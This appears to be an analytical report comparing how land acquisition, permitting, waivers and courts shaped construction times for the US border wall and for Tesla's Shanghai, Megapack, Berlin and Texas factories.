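The government still had to own the land. GAO's *Southwest Border* (2020) found that the Border Patrol planned on 21 to 30 months to acquire private land in south Texas, compared with 12 months elsewhere. By July 2020, three and a half years after President Trump ordered the wall, the government had acquired 135 private tracts along the border and was still working to acquire 991 more.

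Most of that time passed before the government went to court. Once it filed a declaration of taking, the peacetime procedure from 1931, it generally got possession within one to three months. Before filing, officials had to find the owners, survey and appraise each tract, and, as immigration law requires, try to agree on a price. Some counties had poor land records, and one plot of about six acres had at least 87 owners. A 1970 treaty with Mexico forbids barriers that would obstruct or deflect the Rio Grande, so in places the route had to run well north of the river, through the middle of farms. Owners then bargained over gates and irrigation pipes. When planners moved the route, surveyors and appraisers sometimes had to start again. At Hanford, by contrast, the Army had taken possession of the whole central area with one petition and dealt with the owners afterward.

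One 7.6-mile border wall project slipped from September 2019 to December 2020, largely because of problems getting land. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency in charge, made such delays more expensive by signing contracts before it had the land. The Texas Tribune's *The Trump administration awarded border wall contracts to build on land* (2020) describes a contract that CBP suspended after running up "substantial" charges and going more than a year without the land it needed. The Tribune found that CBP cited the cost of delay at least two dozen times when asking judges for immediate possession, often successfully.

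The waiver saved less time in south Texas than elsewhere because officials there spent 21 to 30 months buying land and could have prepared an environmental review in the meantime. Impact statements finished in 2017–2020 took a median of about 37 months, so by a rough calculation the waiver saved 7 to 16 months if a full statement would have been needed, and nothing if a ten-month assessment would have been enough. On federal land there was nothing to buy, so a waiver could save the whole length of the review, minus the time CBP spent on its own shorter studies. For four projects that GAO examined, CBP gave tribes, other agencies and outside groups at least two months to respond.

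CBP and the Defense Department installed about 458 miles of border barrier between January 2017 and January 2021, 62 percent of it on land the federal government already owned. Arizona got 223 miles and Texas only 66, although Texas has more of the border than the other three border states combined. About 81 percent of the total mileage replaced older barriers.

Money was the other limit on the wall. In February 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency and used Defense Department funds to spend more than Congress had provided for it. An appeals court ruled this unlawful in 2020, but the Supreme Court had already let much of the spending continue during the litigation. President Biden paused construction in January 2021, when only about 69 miles had all their planned parts, such as lights and patrol roads. He could not simply abandon the rest, because Congress had set aside money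 in 2019 for fencing in the Rio Grande Valley. In October 2023 his administration waived 26 laws to build about 20 miles there.

Some of the harm fell on people whom the waived laws would have protected. Officials of the Tohono O'odham Nation told GAO that contractors had blasted part of Monument Hill in Arizona, where O'odham and Apache ancestors are buried. Contractors also destroyed a burial site near Quitobaquito Springs that the tribe had tried to protect. After the pause, hillsides eroded where crews had not finished the drainage. In 2023 the government settled lawsuits from states and private groups by promising $45 million for environmental projects.

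### What a president could switch off without Congress

By 2018 a president who wanted a large plant built quickly had the following options.

| Obstacle | What the president could do alone | What needed a new law |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's order queue | Put defense orders first | Seizing the supplier's equipment under a general requisition power |
| Federal environmental review | Have agencies use shorter reviews or emergency arrangements | Exempting any project at will |
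| Air permit for a private plant | Press regulators to decide sooner | Letting the plant go up without one |
| Citizen suits | Ask the Justice Department to support the company in court | Taking away the right to sue |
| Private land | Condemn it for a purpose that Congress has authorized and funded | Condemning it for any other purpose |
| State and local zoning | Very little, except for the government's own buildings | Overriding it for private plants |

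For military construction during a declared emergency, the Secretary of Defense could also set aside laws that had no emergency procedure of their own, if the emergency made it necessary. The Defense Department used this power for some of the border barrier. It would not obviously cover a commercial factory, even one whose products the military wanted.

In April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War, President Truman acted without Congress and ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution, and the government returned the mills.

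A president could also tell the EPA not to act against a favored company. The company would then avoid a lawsuit from the federal government, but state regulators could still act, and anyone nearby with grounds for a citizen suit could still sue.

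## Tesla's Shanghai factory, 2018–2019

Tesla dealt with fewer separate authorities in Shanghai than it would have in the United States. The city government could grant state-owned land, issue local permits and inspect the finished buildings, and the state-owned State Grid supplied electricity. Tesla broke ground in Lingang, an industrial district on the city's southeastern coast, in January 2019 and was making trial cars by late October.

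Shanghai helped Tesla mainly by speeding up approvals. In return, Tesla accepted deadlines and a tax target, and it could lose the land if it missed them badly enough.

### From the agreement to the first cars

Foreign carmakers selling in China previously had to build their cars with a Chinese partner or import them and pay a 25 percent tax, as PMI's *Tesla Gigafactory Shanghai* (2020) explains. In 2018 the national government announced that foreign companies could own car plants outright. Tesla was the first to use the new policy, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). The change was open to other carmakers, not just Tesla, but Tesla could not have built a wholly owned plant without it.

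| Date | Step | Days after groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2018 | Tesla signs an investment agreement with Shanghai | |
| October 17, 2018 | Tesla signs the land contract | |
| December 12, 2018 | Deadline for the city to hand over the land | |
| December 29, 2018 | The construction permit takes effect | |
| January 7, 2019 | Tesla breaks ground | 0 |
| April–June 2019 | Tesla starts moving machinery in | |
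| August 19, 2019 | Officials issue the first acceptance certificate | 224 |
| September 16, 2019 | They issue a second | 252 |
| October 17, 2019 | Grid power arrives; the industry ministry puts Tesla on a list for public review | 283 |
| October 23, 2019 | Tesla announces trial production | 289 |
| November 2019 | The ministry approves Tesla as a carmaker | |
| December 30, 2019 | Fifteen employees receive the first cars | 357 |
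| January 7, 2020 | Deliveries to the public begin | 365 |

The land contract came three months after the agreement, a Shanghai record for a foreign project, according to Huanqiu's *特斯拉上海工厂正式开工建设 系美国之外的首个超级工厂* (2019). Tesla's public forecast at that point was still a cautious two to three years from the start of construction to the start of production, Courthouse News reported.

In early December 2018, Mayor Ying Yong visited the site and urged Tesla to speed up, and the city announced a faster schedule, with partial production to begin in the second half of 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla to Start Production in China Next Year, Shanghai Says* (2018). Any Lingang official who delayed the plant would then have held up something the mayor had publicly promised. Shanghai also put the plant's first phase on its list of major construction projects for 2019, according to Lingang Group's *临港集团特斯拉等4大项目入选本市科技产业类重大建设项目*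 (2019).

### What took 168 days

Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 working days to get its power connection, a figure that became famous as the time it took to build the plant. Monika (2019), in *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt*, cited Xinhua, the state news agency, for the count, which runs from Tesla's application for the connection to the moment the power came on. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) also cited Xinhua, but described the period as running from "permits" to the power hookup. Its subheading gave the same period as the time from permits to a finished plant. PMI, an association of project managers, repeated a similar version a year later.

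The dates rule out the broader reading. Allowing for Chinese public holidays, 168 working days before October 17 is about mid-February 2019, several weeks after groundbreaking. Bloomberg Businessweek equated the 168 working days with six months, but they come to about eight. State Grid did say that its work took six months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Shanghai Plant Gets Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply* (2019). State Grid may have started counting after Tesla applied, or Xinhua may have meant calendar days, and either would put the start even later.

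Tesla therefore took about nine and a half months from groundbreaking to trial production and almost twelve to the first deliveries. The first period is about 70 percent longer than Binder's 168 days and the second is more than twice as long, but nine and a half months is still shorter than Binder's range for most factories.

Tesla also had not finished the factory by then, so the record covers only the part it needed to start selling cars. Monika's *Tesla Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai said to complete four major workshops* describes a document from the local environment authority that divided even the first phase into stages. Tesla would complete the stamping, body, paint and assembly workshops in September 2019, and the seat area and the powertrain and motor workshops in March 2020. Tesla's *Annual Report Pursuant to Section 13 or 15(d)* (2019) gives the plant's installed capacity as 150,000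 cars a year, while the plan agreed with Shanghai was for 500,000.

### How the approvals worked

Tesla got its land from one owner. The city's land bureau had to have the soil and groundwater tested before signing the contract, and then had 40 working days to hand over a cleared site. At Hanford, the Army needed a court order to enter the land and was still settling with owners more than three years later.

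Shanghai was beginning to issue permits for parts of a building, whereas builders usually need a permit for the whole building before they can start. Tesla's first construction permit covered two stages of work and lasted 180 days, according to the news site Teslarati. It took effect 17 days after the deadline for handing over the land, and Tesla broke ground nine days later.

Other builders in Shanghai could get similar treatment. The city began reforming its construction permits around 2018, at about the time Tesla arrived. Under the reform, a builder can get a permit to drive foundation piles before it has permission for the building itself. Qiu (2024), citing the city's housing and construction commission, reported that Shanghai issued 363 of these permits in 2023 and that projects started two to three months earlier on average. American air rules still forbid this kind of early start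 for polluting units.

Officials inspected the plant in parts too. On July 11, 2019, Lingang set up a special group so that inspections could finish when construction did, according to Global Times' *Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai receives first comprehensive acceptance certificate* (2019). The first certificate came on August 19, within three days of Tesla's application, a time the newspaper called a record. The group had existed for more than five weeks by then, so the three days cover only the last step of the inspection. Ruffo (2019), in *Gigafactory 3 Receives Another Comprehensive Acceptance Certificate*, reported a second certificate in September.

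Another method is to approve an application before all the papers are ready. The official tells the applicant what the law requires, and the applicant promises to comply. The regulator finds out whether the applicant kept its promise only after work has begun. The Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *临港新片区进一步优化电力接入营商环境实施方案（试行）* (2021) adopted this method for power lines and told departments to handle such applications in parallel and within two days. These rules came two years after Tesla's connection, so they show where the system was heading but not exactly what Tesla received.

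To connect the plant to the grid, State Grid laid 55 kilometers of cable and about 17 kilometers of ducts. At first the line supplied an eighth of the power the full plant would need, which was enough to begin production.

Wenhui Daily's *7箱泡面与177项政策* (2019) adds that officials completed the plant's water connection in four days. It also reports that the four main permits for a privately financed industrial project in Lingang take five days, but it doesn't say that Tesla got them that fast. The headline refers to seven boxes of instant noodles that reporters saw in an official's office and took as a sign of hard work. Much of the evidence on Lingang's approvals is similarly admiring. In January 2020 the city's party secretary toured the plant, and SHEITC's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai* (2020), a statement from the city's industry commission, called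 for making "Tesla Speed" normal across Shanghai. Officials were using the plant to attract other investors, so they had an incentive to publish their shortest times and leave out complaints.

The main dates are more reliable than the records because outsiders could check them. Foreign reporters watched the plant being built, and Tesla would have risked legal trouble by misreporting its progress to shareholders. Ivan Su, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the speed of the approvals had surprised him. "When they want to, they can push things through very quickly," he said.

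### Which of these steps saved time

Shanghai appears to have shortened the approval steps for the car plant without skipping any. The environment authority's document shows that the plant went through that office, but not how closely officials examined the plant.

| Step | What officials did | Likely effect on the first cars |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Signed a contract within three months of the agreement | Large: nothing could start without it |
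| Construction permit | Approved the work in stages | Perhaps two to three months, if Tesla gained as much as the city's later average |
| Building inspection | Inspected parts as Tesla finished them | Small |
| Grid power | Built the line in six to eight months | Possibly large |
| Approval as a carmaker | Listed Tesla in October and approved it in November | None on construction, but a delay could have held up sales |

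The three-day certificate probably mattered least, although it got the most attention. Liao (2019) wrote in *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase on Path to Finish Line* that Tesla might build its assembly lines next. But Tesla told shareholders in its *TSLA Update Letter 2019 2Q* (2019) that it had begun moving machinery into the factory between April and June, so it had not been waiting for the certificate.

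The power line is more likely to have been on the critical path, because Tesla announced trial production six days after the power came on. If the connection had taken a year from a mid-February application, the power would have come on four months later, and trial production would also have been delayed unless Tesla could have used a temporary supply.

The industry ministry approved Tesla's production in two steps. Bloomberg describes the October list as one for consideration, open to public review until October 23. Dixon reported in *Tesla Secures Manufacturing License For Gigafactory 3* that the ministry agreed in November to let Tesla's Shanghai company make electric cars. Tesla had already built trial cars by then, so waiting for this approval could have delayed deliveries but not the factory's construction.

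Tesla reached production 14 to 26 months ahead of its own earlier forecast. Faster permits cannot explain all of that, because Tesla was building a car it already made in California and had postponed several workshops. The forecast may have assumed ordinary Chinese permitting, or it may just have been cautious. Tesla's next plant, near Berlin, is a better test of how much permits matter.

### Tesla's bargain with the city

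Tesla paid 973 million yuan, about $141 million, to use 86 hectares of state-owned land for 50 years. According to the Pudong New Area government's *Tesla purchases land for plant in Shanghai* (2018), this was also the city's starting price, which suggests that nobody bid against Tesla. The Lingang authorities had confirmed in August that the company would take part in the sale. The price works out at 1,125 yuan per square meter, but without comparable sales it is hard to tell whether that was a bargain.

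When Tesla signed for the land, it had not said how it would pay for the factory. By October 2019 it had borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars from local banks. BamSEC's *Material contracts*, a collection of Tesla's securities filings, includes an agreement with four Chinese lenders, three of them among the country's largest state-owned banks. These banks would have borne part of the loss if the plant had failed. Credit on this scale can shorten construction as much as a permit can, because a company cannot order equipment while it is still raising money.

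The central government also helped Tesla sell cars. In August 2019 it exempted the company's models from a 10 percent purchase tax, a benefit that usually went only to electric cars from Chinese companies. Tesla said this would save buyers up to about 99,000 yuan per car. The exemption made the factory a safer investment, though it didn't help with construction.

The terms Shanghai wanted in return are unusually clear because Tesla had to file the land contract with American securities regulators. The Shanghai Planning and Land Resource Administration Bureau's *Grant Contract for State-owned Construction Land Use Right in Shanghai City* (2018) set them.

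| Requirement | Target | Penalty for missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Start building | By June 12, 2019 | Tesla loses half or all of a deposit; after a year's delay, the city may take back the land |
| Finish building | By June 12, 2021 | The same, with a smaller deposit |
| Investment | At least 14.08 billion yuan | Tesla pays a share of the land price equal to the share of investment missing |
| Taxes | At least 2.23 billion yuan a year by the end of 2023 | Tesla pays a fifth of the shortfall; below 80 percent of the target, the city may take back the land |

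The deposits came to a fifth of the land price, or about 195 million yuan. More than half of that depended on starting construction on time. Tesla also had to begin production by December 12, 2021.

The contract also made the city pay for delays, which American permit offices rarely have to do. If the land bureau handed over the site late, it owed Tesla 0.1 percent of the money Tesla had already paid, or up to 973,000 yuan, for each day of delay. After 60 days, Tesla could cancel the contract and collect twice its deposit.

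If the city took the land back because Tesla had missed the tax target, it would refund the part of the land price that covered the unused years and pay for what the buildings were still worth. The contract also let the city end the deal over serious pollution and charge Tesla for cleaning up the soil and groundwater.

The deadlines were too loose to explain much of the speed. Tesla started building five months before it had to and reached trial production more than two years early. The tax target probably mattered more, since it gave officials a reason to want the plant running soon. Tesla described the target in a quarterly filing, and Bloomberg's *Tesla to Pay China $323 Million a Year in Taxes* (2019) then brought it to wider attention.

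Shanghai's bet on Tesla succeeded. *Tesla earned RMB 88 billion in revenue in China last year* (Lei, 2022) takes its figure for 2021 from the company's annual filing. The contract had set a target of 75 billion yuan in annual sales from the plant by the end of 2023. Tesla's revenue in China differs from the plant's sales because the plant also exports, but the comparison suggests the target was within easy reach. Lei also mentions a cash award of 38 million yuan from Shanghai, which is small next to the taxes the city expected. By July 2026 the plant had made more than 4.5 million cars, over 45 percent of all the cars Tesla had built, according to the Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Shanghai Gigafactory underpins Tesla's 10-million-EV milestone*.

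### A second plant, five years later

Tesla later built another factory in Lingang to make Megapacks, container-sized batteries that store power for the grid. That project shows whether the city could repeat its performance.

| | Car plant | Megapack plant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the city | July 10, 2018 | April 9, 2023 |
| Land contract | October 17, 2018 | December 22, 2023 |
| Construction permit | December 29, 2018 | May 13, 2024 |
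| Groundbreaking | January 7, 2019 | May 23, 2024 |
| Production begins | October 2019 (trial) | February 11, 2025 |
| Groundbreaking to production | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| Agreement to production | 15.5 months | 22 months |

Tesla's battery plant in Shanghai was also built quickly. Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Construction of Tesla Shanghai Megafactory in Lin-gang Special Area nears completion* (2024) reported that the building was expected to take seven months, and production began two months later, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). The plant cost 1.45 billion yuan, about a tenth of the minimum for the car plant's first phase, so it should have been quicker to build. But Tesla had also built quickly on a larger scale in 2020, when the main building of the car plant's second phase took less than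 five months, according to a Global Times report cited by PMI.

The steps before construction took much longer for Tesla's Megapack plant than for its car plant in 2018. Tesla signed the land contract eight months after the agreement, compared with three months for the car plant, and broke ground five months later. When it got the land, Tesla planned to start building in the first quarter of 2024 and producing in the fourth, according to China Daily's *Tesla acquires land for megapack plant in Shanghai* (2023). It missed both dates. Tesla may have been in less of a hurry this time, so the delay does not prove that officials had slowed down.

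Official accounts left out the slow part. In *再次刷新“临港速度”* (2024), Xinmin Evening News praised the plant for taking one month from talks to signing. *Tesla secures major construction permit* (Shi, 2024) says the permit came less than three months after Tesla agreed to put the plant in Lingang. By the dates in the table, it came 13 months after the agreement and almost five months after the land contract. As with the 168 days, the time depends on the start date.

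Xinmin Evening News reports that officials formed a task force for the plant and brought the relevant departments together every week. They let Tesla survey the site early and arranged temporary land, power and water for the builders. Tesla also used a new "project service package," in which officials listed every requirement and worked out the order of steps before the formal applications began. Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024) says the package had been in use since December 2023, five months before the permit.

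Officials came closest to skipping a step over access to the site. Water surrounded it on three sides, and a river separated it from the road to the west. The city's plan had no bridge there, and according to Ding (2025), in *在特斯拉中国工厂能看到什么*, the approvals alone for changing the plan could have taken a year. Lingang avoided revising the plan by including two bridges in a water infrastructure project. This had the same effect as a waiver, though nobody had to issue one. Ding presents it as good service to business, but it also bypassed whatever checks a change of plan would have involved.

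The bridges did not necessarily save Tesla a year. Xinmin Evening News reports that the site had two other exits, to the north and south, through which moving people and materials was hard but possible. Without the bridges, Tesla could probably have started building on time but worked more slowly.

Lingang has since sped up approvals further. The Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Lin-gang Special Area recognized for enhancing business environment* describes a project for the aircraft maker Boeing that got its land and permits and broke ground on the same day. Officials can only do this if they and the company have already settled the design, site and conditions. Much of the work a permit office would normally do after receiving an application was done in the months before it, and the one-day figure doesn't include those months.

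## Tesla's Berlin factory, 2019–2022, and how much of its delay was permitting

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced on November 12, 2019 that the company would build its first European car factory near Berlin. Trial production in Shanghai had begun three weeks earlier. The German site was in Grünheide, a municipality of about 9,000 people in Brandenburg. In its permit application, Tesla planned to start production there in July 2021. The first customers received their cars on March 22, 2022, more than eight months after the planned start of production and 28 months after the announcement.

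Tesla had largely completed its Berlin car factory by the time its main permit arrived on March 4, 2022, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Tesla's Berlin gigafactory will accelerate shift to electric cars*. Permitting could therefore delay the opening only by interrupting construction or by keeping a finished plant idle. German bureaucracy is nevertheless the usual explanation for the delay. Hetzner (2022), in *At long last, Tesla's German car factory might finally open*, called the plant a cautionary tale that had helped build support for reform, and noted that Germany's new government planned to halve permit times.

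### One permit for the whole plant

A large German factory needs an emission-control permit under the Federal Immission Control Act, which limits air pollution, noise and other harm from industrial sites. The state environment agency consults other authorities and issues a single decision, which replaces most of the approvals a builder would otherwise need separately. Amtsblatt für Brandenburg's *Genehmigung für Errichtung und Betrieb einer Anlage* (2022), the notice in the state's official gazette, shows that Tesla's permit included the building permit and approvals for storing flammable liquids, emitting greenhouse gases and building at night.

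The permit also included eight exemptions the agency had granted from the bans that apply in the drinking-water protection zone, which covers much of the site. Two concerned a ban on industrial plants that handle large amounts of substances harmful to water. Another exemption covered the breeding and resting places of woodpeckers and buzzards.

Anyone can object to a plant like this one. Once an application is complete, the agency publishes it and makes the documents available to the public for a month. People can object in writing during that month and for a short time afterward, and the agency can then hold a hearing to discuss the objections with the company. If the company later changes the plant in a way that could cause new harm to others, the agency has to publish the new documents and take objections again.

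The agency is supposed to decide within seven months of receiving a complete application, or ten if the case is difficult. Tesla's procedure took 26 months, from January 3, 2020 to March 4, 2022. The main reason was that Tesla changed the project several times, according to the state environment ministry's *Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg erteilt Genehmigung für Tesla-Fabrik in Grünheide (Mark)* (MLUK, 2022). The agency therefore put documents on display again in June 2020 and June 2021. The last papers arrived in December 2021, and the agency decided less than three months later.

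The agency had to consider opinions from 15 authorities on Tesla's application, and the file ran to more than 23,700 pages in 66 binders. The decision was 536 pages long and set more than 400 conditions.

Politicians helped from the start. The state premier's office formed a task force ten days after Musk's announcement, and the task force met 26 times before the permit came, according to Staatskanzlei Brandenburg's *Landesumweltamt erteilt Genehmigungsbescheid für Tesla-Autofabrik* (2022). Ministries, local officials and Tesla delegates used the meetings to coordinate the project. Clean Energy Wire says the task force did not interfere in the permit decision. The federal economy minister also promised Musk "every assistance you need."

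Tesla also did not need to have the land rezoned, even though it was forest. Brandenburg had reserved the plot for industry for about 20 years, and BMW had once considered it for a car plant. Tesla bought about three square kilometers of it.

### Building on early-start permits

Tesla built in the meantime under early-start permits, which section 8a of the same act allows on three conditions. A favorable final decision must be likely. The public or the builder must have a legitimate interest in an early start. The builder must promise to pay for any damage and to restore the site if the agency refuses the final permit. The agency can revoke an early-start permit at any time and demand a deposit.

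LAI's *Verfahrensbeschleunigung durch Teilgenehmigung und vorzeitigen Beginn* (2026), guidance from a working group of federal and state environment officials, explains how agencies should use this power. An agency must normally grant permission if the conditions are met. The more a builder wants to construct, the more confident the agency must be in its forecast that the project will be approved, but the forecast does not bind the agency. The work must also be reversible. Under the guidance, nearly any building meets this condition because it can be demolished, so the practical limit is whether the builder can afford to remove it.

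According to the guidance, early-start permits also do not speed up the final permit. Each application gives the agency extra work, which can lengthen the main procedure in complicated cases. Tesla's case was complicated, and the company received 19 early-start permits. The gazette lists 27 separate decisions once parts and amendments are included. The agency issued them between February 13, 2020 and January 7, 2022, about one every four weeks, while also trying to finish the main review.

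With these permits, Tesla put up most of the buildings, laid pipes and power lines, and installed and tested most of the machinery. Section 8a covers tests of whether a plant works but not ordinary operation. In January 2022 the agency let Tesla join up to 2,000 car bodies as part of the tests but forbade it to sell the resulting cars. Jörg Steinbach, the state's economy minister, had called selling cars before the final permit "definitely a red line for us" (Hetzner, 2021, *The start date for Tesla's Berlin plant has been delayed*).

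| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 12, 2019 | Musk announces the plant |
| January 3, 2020 | The permit procedure opens |
| February 13, 2020 | First early-start permit, for clearing the site |
| February 15–20, 2020 | A court halts the tree felling |
| Spring 2020 | Construction begins |
| September 23–October 2, 2020 | Hearing on 414 objections |
| December 2020 | Courts halt further felling, then allow most of it |
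| June 2021 | Machine tests begin; Tesla adds a battery plant to its application |
| July 2021 | Tesla's original date for starting production |
| November 22, 2021 | The third public consultation closes, with 813 objections |
| December 2021 | Tesla submits its last documents |
| March 4, 2022 | The agency grants the final permit |
| March 18, 2022 | The machine tests end |
| March 22, 2022 | First deliveries |

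If the agency had refused the final permit, Tesla would have had to tear down the plant and replant the forest. The state held a €100 million deposit to cover that work, about 2 percent of the €5 billion project cost reported in the media. Tesla stood to lose far more on the factory itself.

Few people expected a refusal. Steinbach said he was "totally relaxed" about the approval. At the public hearing in 2020, critics complained that the agency had already signaled it saw no general obstacles, while more than 400 objections were still unanswered. Their complaint applies to the law as much as to the agency, because Section 8a requires officials to predict approval before they can allow early construction. The agency issued Tesla's first early-start permit seven months before the hearing, and it had approved several stages of the work by the time opponents could argue their case in person.

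### What the courts stopped

Environmental groups went to court twice over tree felling. The first dispute began on February 14, 2020, when the administrative court in Frankfurt (Oder), a city on the Polish border, refused to stop the clearing of 92 hectares. A higher court halted the work late the next day. The judges reasoned that crews needed only three more days and would have finished before the court could decide the groups' appeal, according to Autovista24's *Court stops Tesla’s work on German factory*. The higher court let the work resume on February 20, DW's *Tesla wins court approval to build Gigafactory in Germany* (2020) reported.

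The halt lasted five days. Organiska (2020), in *Clearing stop on February 15, 2020 on the planned Tesla site*, a post on a local blog, explained that Tesla had to finish felling by March 1 or wait until autumn. If the judges had taken two weeks, the project could have lost more than half a year.

Tesla won partly because it was cutting a commercial forest. According to the LAI guidance's summary of the ruling, felling trees in such a forest can count as reversible because the owner would harvest them and replant anyway. Clearing an old natural forest would be harder to defend under section 8a, because nobody could restore it within a reasonable time.

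The second dispute was over another 83 hectares, which Tesla wanted for pipelines and storage. The Green League and the Nature and Biodiversity Conservation Union (NABU) argued that felling would kill hibernating snakes and lizards. In the second week of December 2020, the lower court stopped the work, then allowed it again on December 10, but the higher court stopped it within hours. On December 18, the higher court limited the ban to the edges of the site, where the reptiles could still be, DW reported.

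Tesla was also late with its €100 million deposit. In December 2020 the agency suspended two early-start permits, for machinery and for clearing, until the company provided the deposit, according to JURIST's *German court bars Tesla from clearing trees* (2020). Tesla had also missed a deadline to explain how it would pay to restore the site, according to Euronews (2020). It paid the deposit in January 2021. The suspension may have delayed the machinery for longer than the judges delayed the felling, and Tesla could have avoided it.

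In June 2021 the two groups went to court to stop the machine tests. According to the court's announcement of its decision (Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder), 2021), the case raised many complex questions, including whether the finished plant would meet the rules on major accidents. The judges could not settle these quickly, so they weighed the interests on each side and found for Tesla. They held against the groups their failure to stop previous early-start permits from becoming final and their decision to wait until Tesla had built much of the plant.

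To preserve their position, opponents would have had to challenge the early-start permits as they came out, roughly one a month. Each covered a small and apparently reversible piece of work. This supports the argument American campaigners make against the EPA's proposal on early construction. The finished buildings and expired deadlines weakened the case against the tests, although the court did not approve the tests simply because Tesla had spent so much money.

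Court orders stopped tree felling for about two weeks in total. Tesla could keep building on land it had already cleared, so the orders accounted for only a small part of the plant's delay.

### The water license

The other dispute was over water. The Berlin Spectator (2022) reported that Tesla expected to use about 1.4 million cubic meters a year in a region that had suffered several dry summers. The local water association planned to supply Tesla partly by pumping more groundwater at its Eggersdorf waterworks. In February 2020 the state licensed the association to take about 3.8 million cubic meters a year there, and environmental groups sued.

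On March 4, 2022, the same day that Tesla received its permit, the court declared the water license unlawful and unenforceable (Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder), *Urteil im Verfahren über Klage gegen die wasserrechtliche Bewilligung*, 2022). The association had increased the amount of groundwater it asked for after the public saw its application in 2018, and officials had not consulted the public again. The judges found nothing wrong with the amount and said there was enough groundwater in the long term. They said the state could fix the mistake with a new consultation.

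In the meantime, the state let the water association pump as much as the license would have allowed, although a court had just suspended the license. Basic Thinking (2022) reported two weeks later that the environment agency would tolerate pumping of 3.8 million cubic meters a year, up from 2.6 million. The association then dropped its threat to cancel Tesla's supply contract, and the plant opened on time.

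In December 2021 the local water association decided to cap water use for residents and businesses across its area. Tesla cut its planned use by changing its heating and cooling systems, but the region still had to share a limited supply with a very large new customer.

### The battery plant

In June 2021, a month before production was originally due to start, Tesla asked to add a battery-cell plant. The state decided the change was large enough to need a new public consultation, which was due to run until mid-August. The final stage, an online exchange that replaced a hearing during the pandemic, did not close until November 22. Officials had to consider 813 objections, almost twice as many as in the previous round.

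The state premier's office says the late addition of the battery plant lengthened the procedure. Tesla did not need batteries from that plant to open the car factory. IndustryWeek's *Tesla Finally Gets Green Light to Start Production in Germany* (2022) describes the battery plant as still unbuilt when the permit arrived. If Tesla had applied for the battery plant separately, the car factory might have received its permit in 2021.

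However, the agency was not close to approving the car plant when Tesla changed its plans, eight months after the October 2020 hearing. Tesla had told a court in April 2021 that German approval law was slowing the shift to clean industry. IndustryWeek suggests that the slow permitting and Tesla's changes made each other worse, because the long wait gave Tesla an opportunity to ask for more.

### Shanghai, Berlin and Texas

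Commentators usually compare Berlin with Shanghai, where Tesla delivered cars within a year of breaking ground and officials approved the work in stages. But Tesla built the Berlin plant during the pandemic and a worldwide shortage of computer chips, and had finished the Shanghai plant before either affected carmakers.

Tesla's plant near Austin, Texas, is a better comparison. Tesla announced it on July 22, 2020, started building that month and delivered the first cars on April 7, 2022. The two plants had the same owner, made the same car model and went through most of the same difficult years, but only the Berlin plant had to wait for a single large permit with a public objection stage.

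| | Shanghai | Berlin, from first felling | Berlin, from late May 2020 | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | July 2018 | November 2019 | November 2019 | July 2020 |
| Groundbreaking | January 2019 | February 2020 | May 2020 | July 2020 |
| First deliveries | December 2019 | March 2022 | March 2022 | April 2022 |
| Months from announcement to groundbreaking | 6 | 3 | 6 | Under 1 |
| Months from groundbreaking to first deliveries | 12 | 25 | 22 | About 20 |
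| Total months | 18 | 28 | 28 | About 20 |

Berlin has two columns because its construction start date is debatable. Crews began felling trees in February 2020, but the state government says only that construction began in spring, so the second column assumes the end of spring. The second column may be the fairer comparison with Shanghai, where the city had to hand Tesla a cleared site. The announcement dates also mark different stages of each project. For Shanghai, the table uses the day Tesla signed its agreement with the city. In Texas, Tesla negotiated local tax breaks before it named the site, so the table leaves out some of the preparation.

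Tesla started work in Germany about as quickly as it had in Shanghai. It began clearing the forest three months after announcing the factory and started building within about six months, compared with six months in Shanghai.

Berlin fell behind Shanghai during construction. It took 10 to 13 months longer to get from groundbreaking to first deliveries, but Texas also took about eight months longer than Shanghai, and German permits cannot explain the delay in Texas. On this comparison, causes common to both plants account for 60 to 80 percent of Berlin's extra time. That leaves two to five months for everything particular to Berlin, including the permit, the court orders and the late deposit.

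The pandemic slowed both plants by disrupting travel, labor and machinery deliveries, as did the chip shortage in 2021. The Berlin factory was also more ambitious than the first part of Shanghai to open. Its plan included a foundry, a seat workshop and powertrain manufacturing. The Berlin Spectator blames both the pandemic and regulation for the late opening, and Clean Energy Wire mentions construction delays as well as missing approvals. Neither estimates how much of the delay came from each of these causes.

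Tesla's Texas factory is a weak control for Berlin, partly because it is only one plant. Tesla also introduced a new battery design in Texas, which may have caused delays that Berlin did not face. If so, Berlin might have opened sooner without its permit problems than the Texas figures suggest, and permitting would account for more of its delay. The two projects also competed for the same managers and equipment suppliers. If Tesla expected the German permit to be late, it had reason to send people and machines to Texas first.

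### How long a finished plant waited

Another way to measure the permit delay is to estimate when Tesla could have started selling cars if it had already held the permit. In October 2021 the agency allowed another round of machine tests, and Musk held a public fair at the plant. Investors took the fair as a sign that the opening was close, and Tesla had forecast at the start of the year that production would begin in late 2021. If the plant was ready by the end of October, Tesla waited almost five months to start selling cars.

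Tesla later gave the agency a very different account, in which the final permit caused no delay. In a 2022 letter about its machine tests, *Übersendung des Abschlussberichts Anlagenprüfungen*, the company wrote that regular production would not have been possible in early March anyway. Safety checks and quality tests in the press, body, paint and assembly shops ran until March 18.

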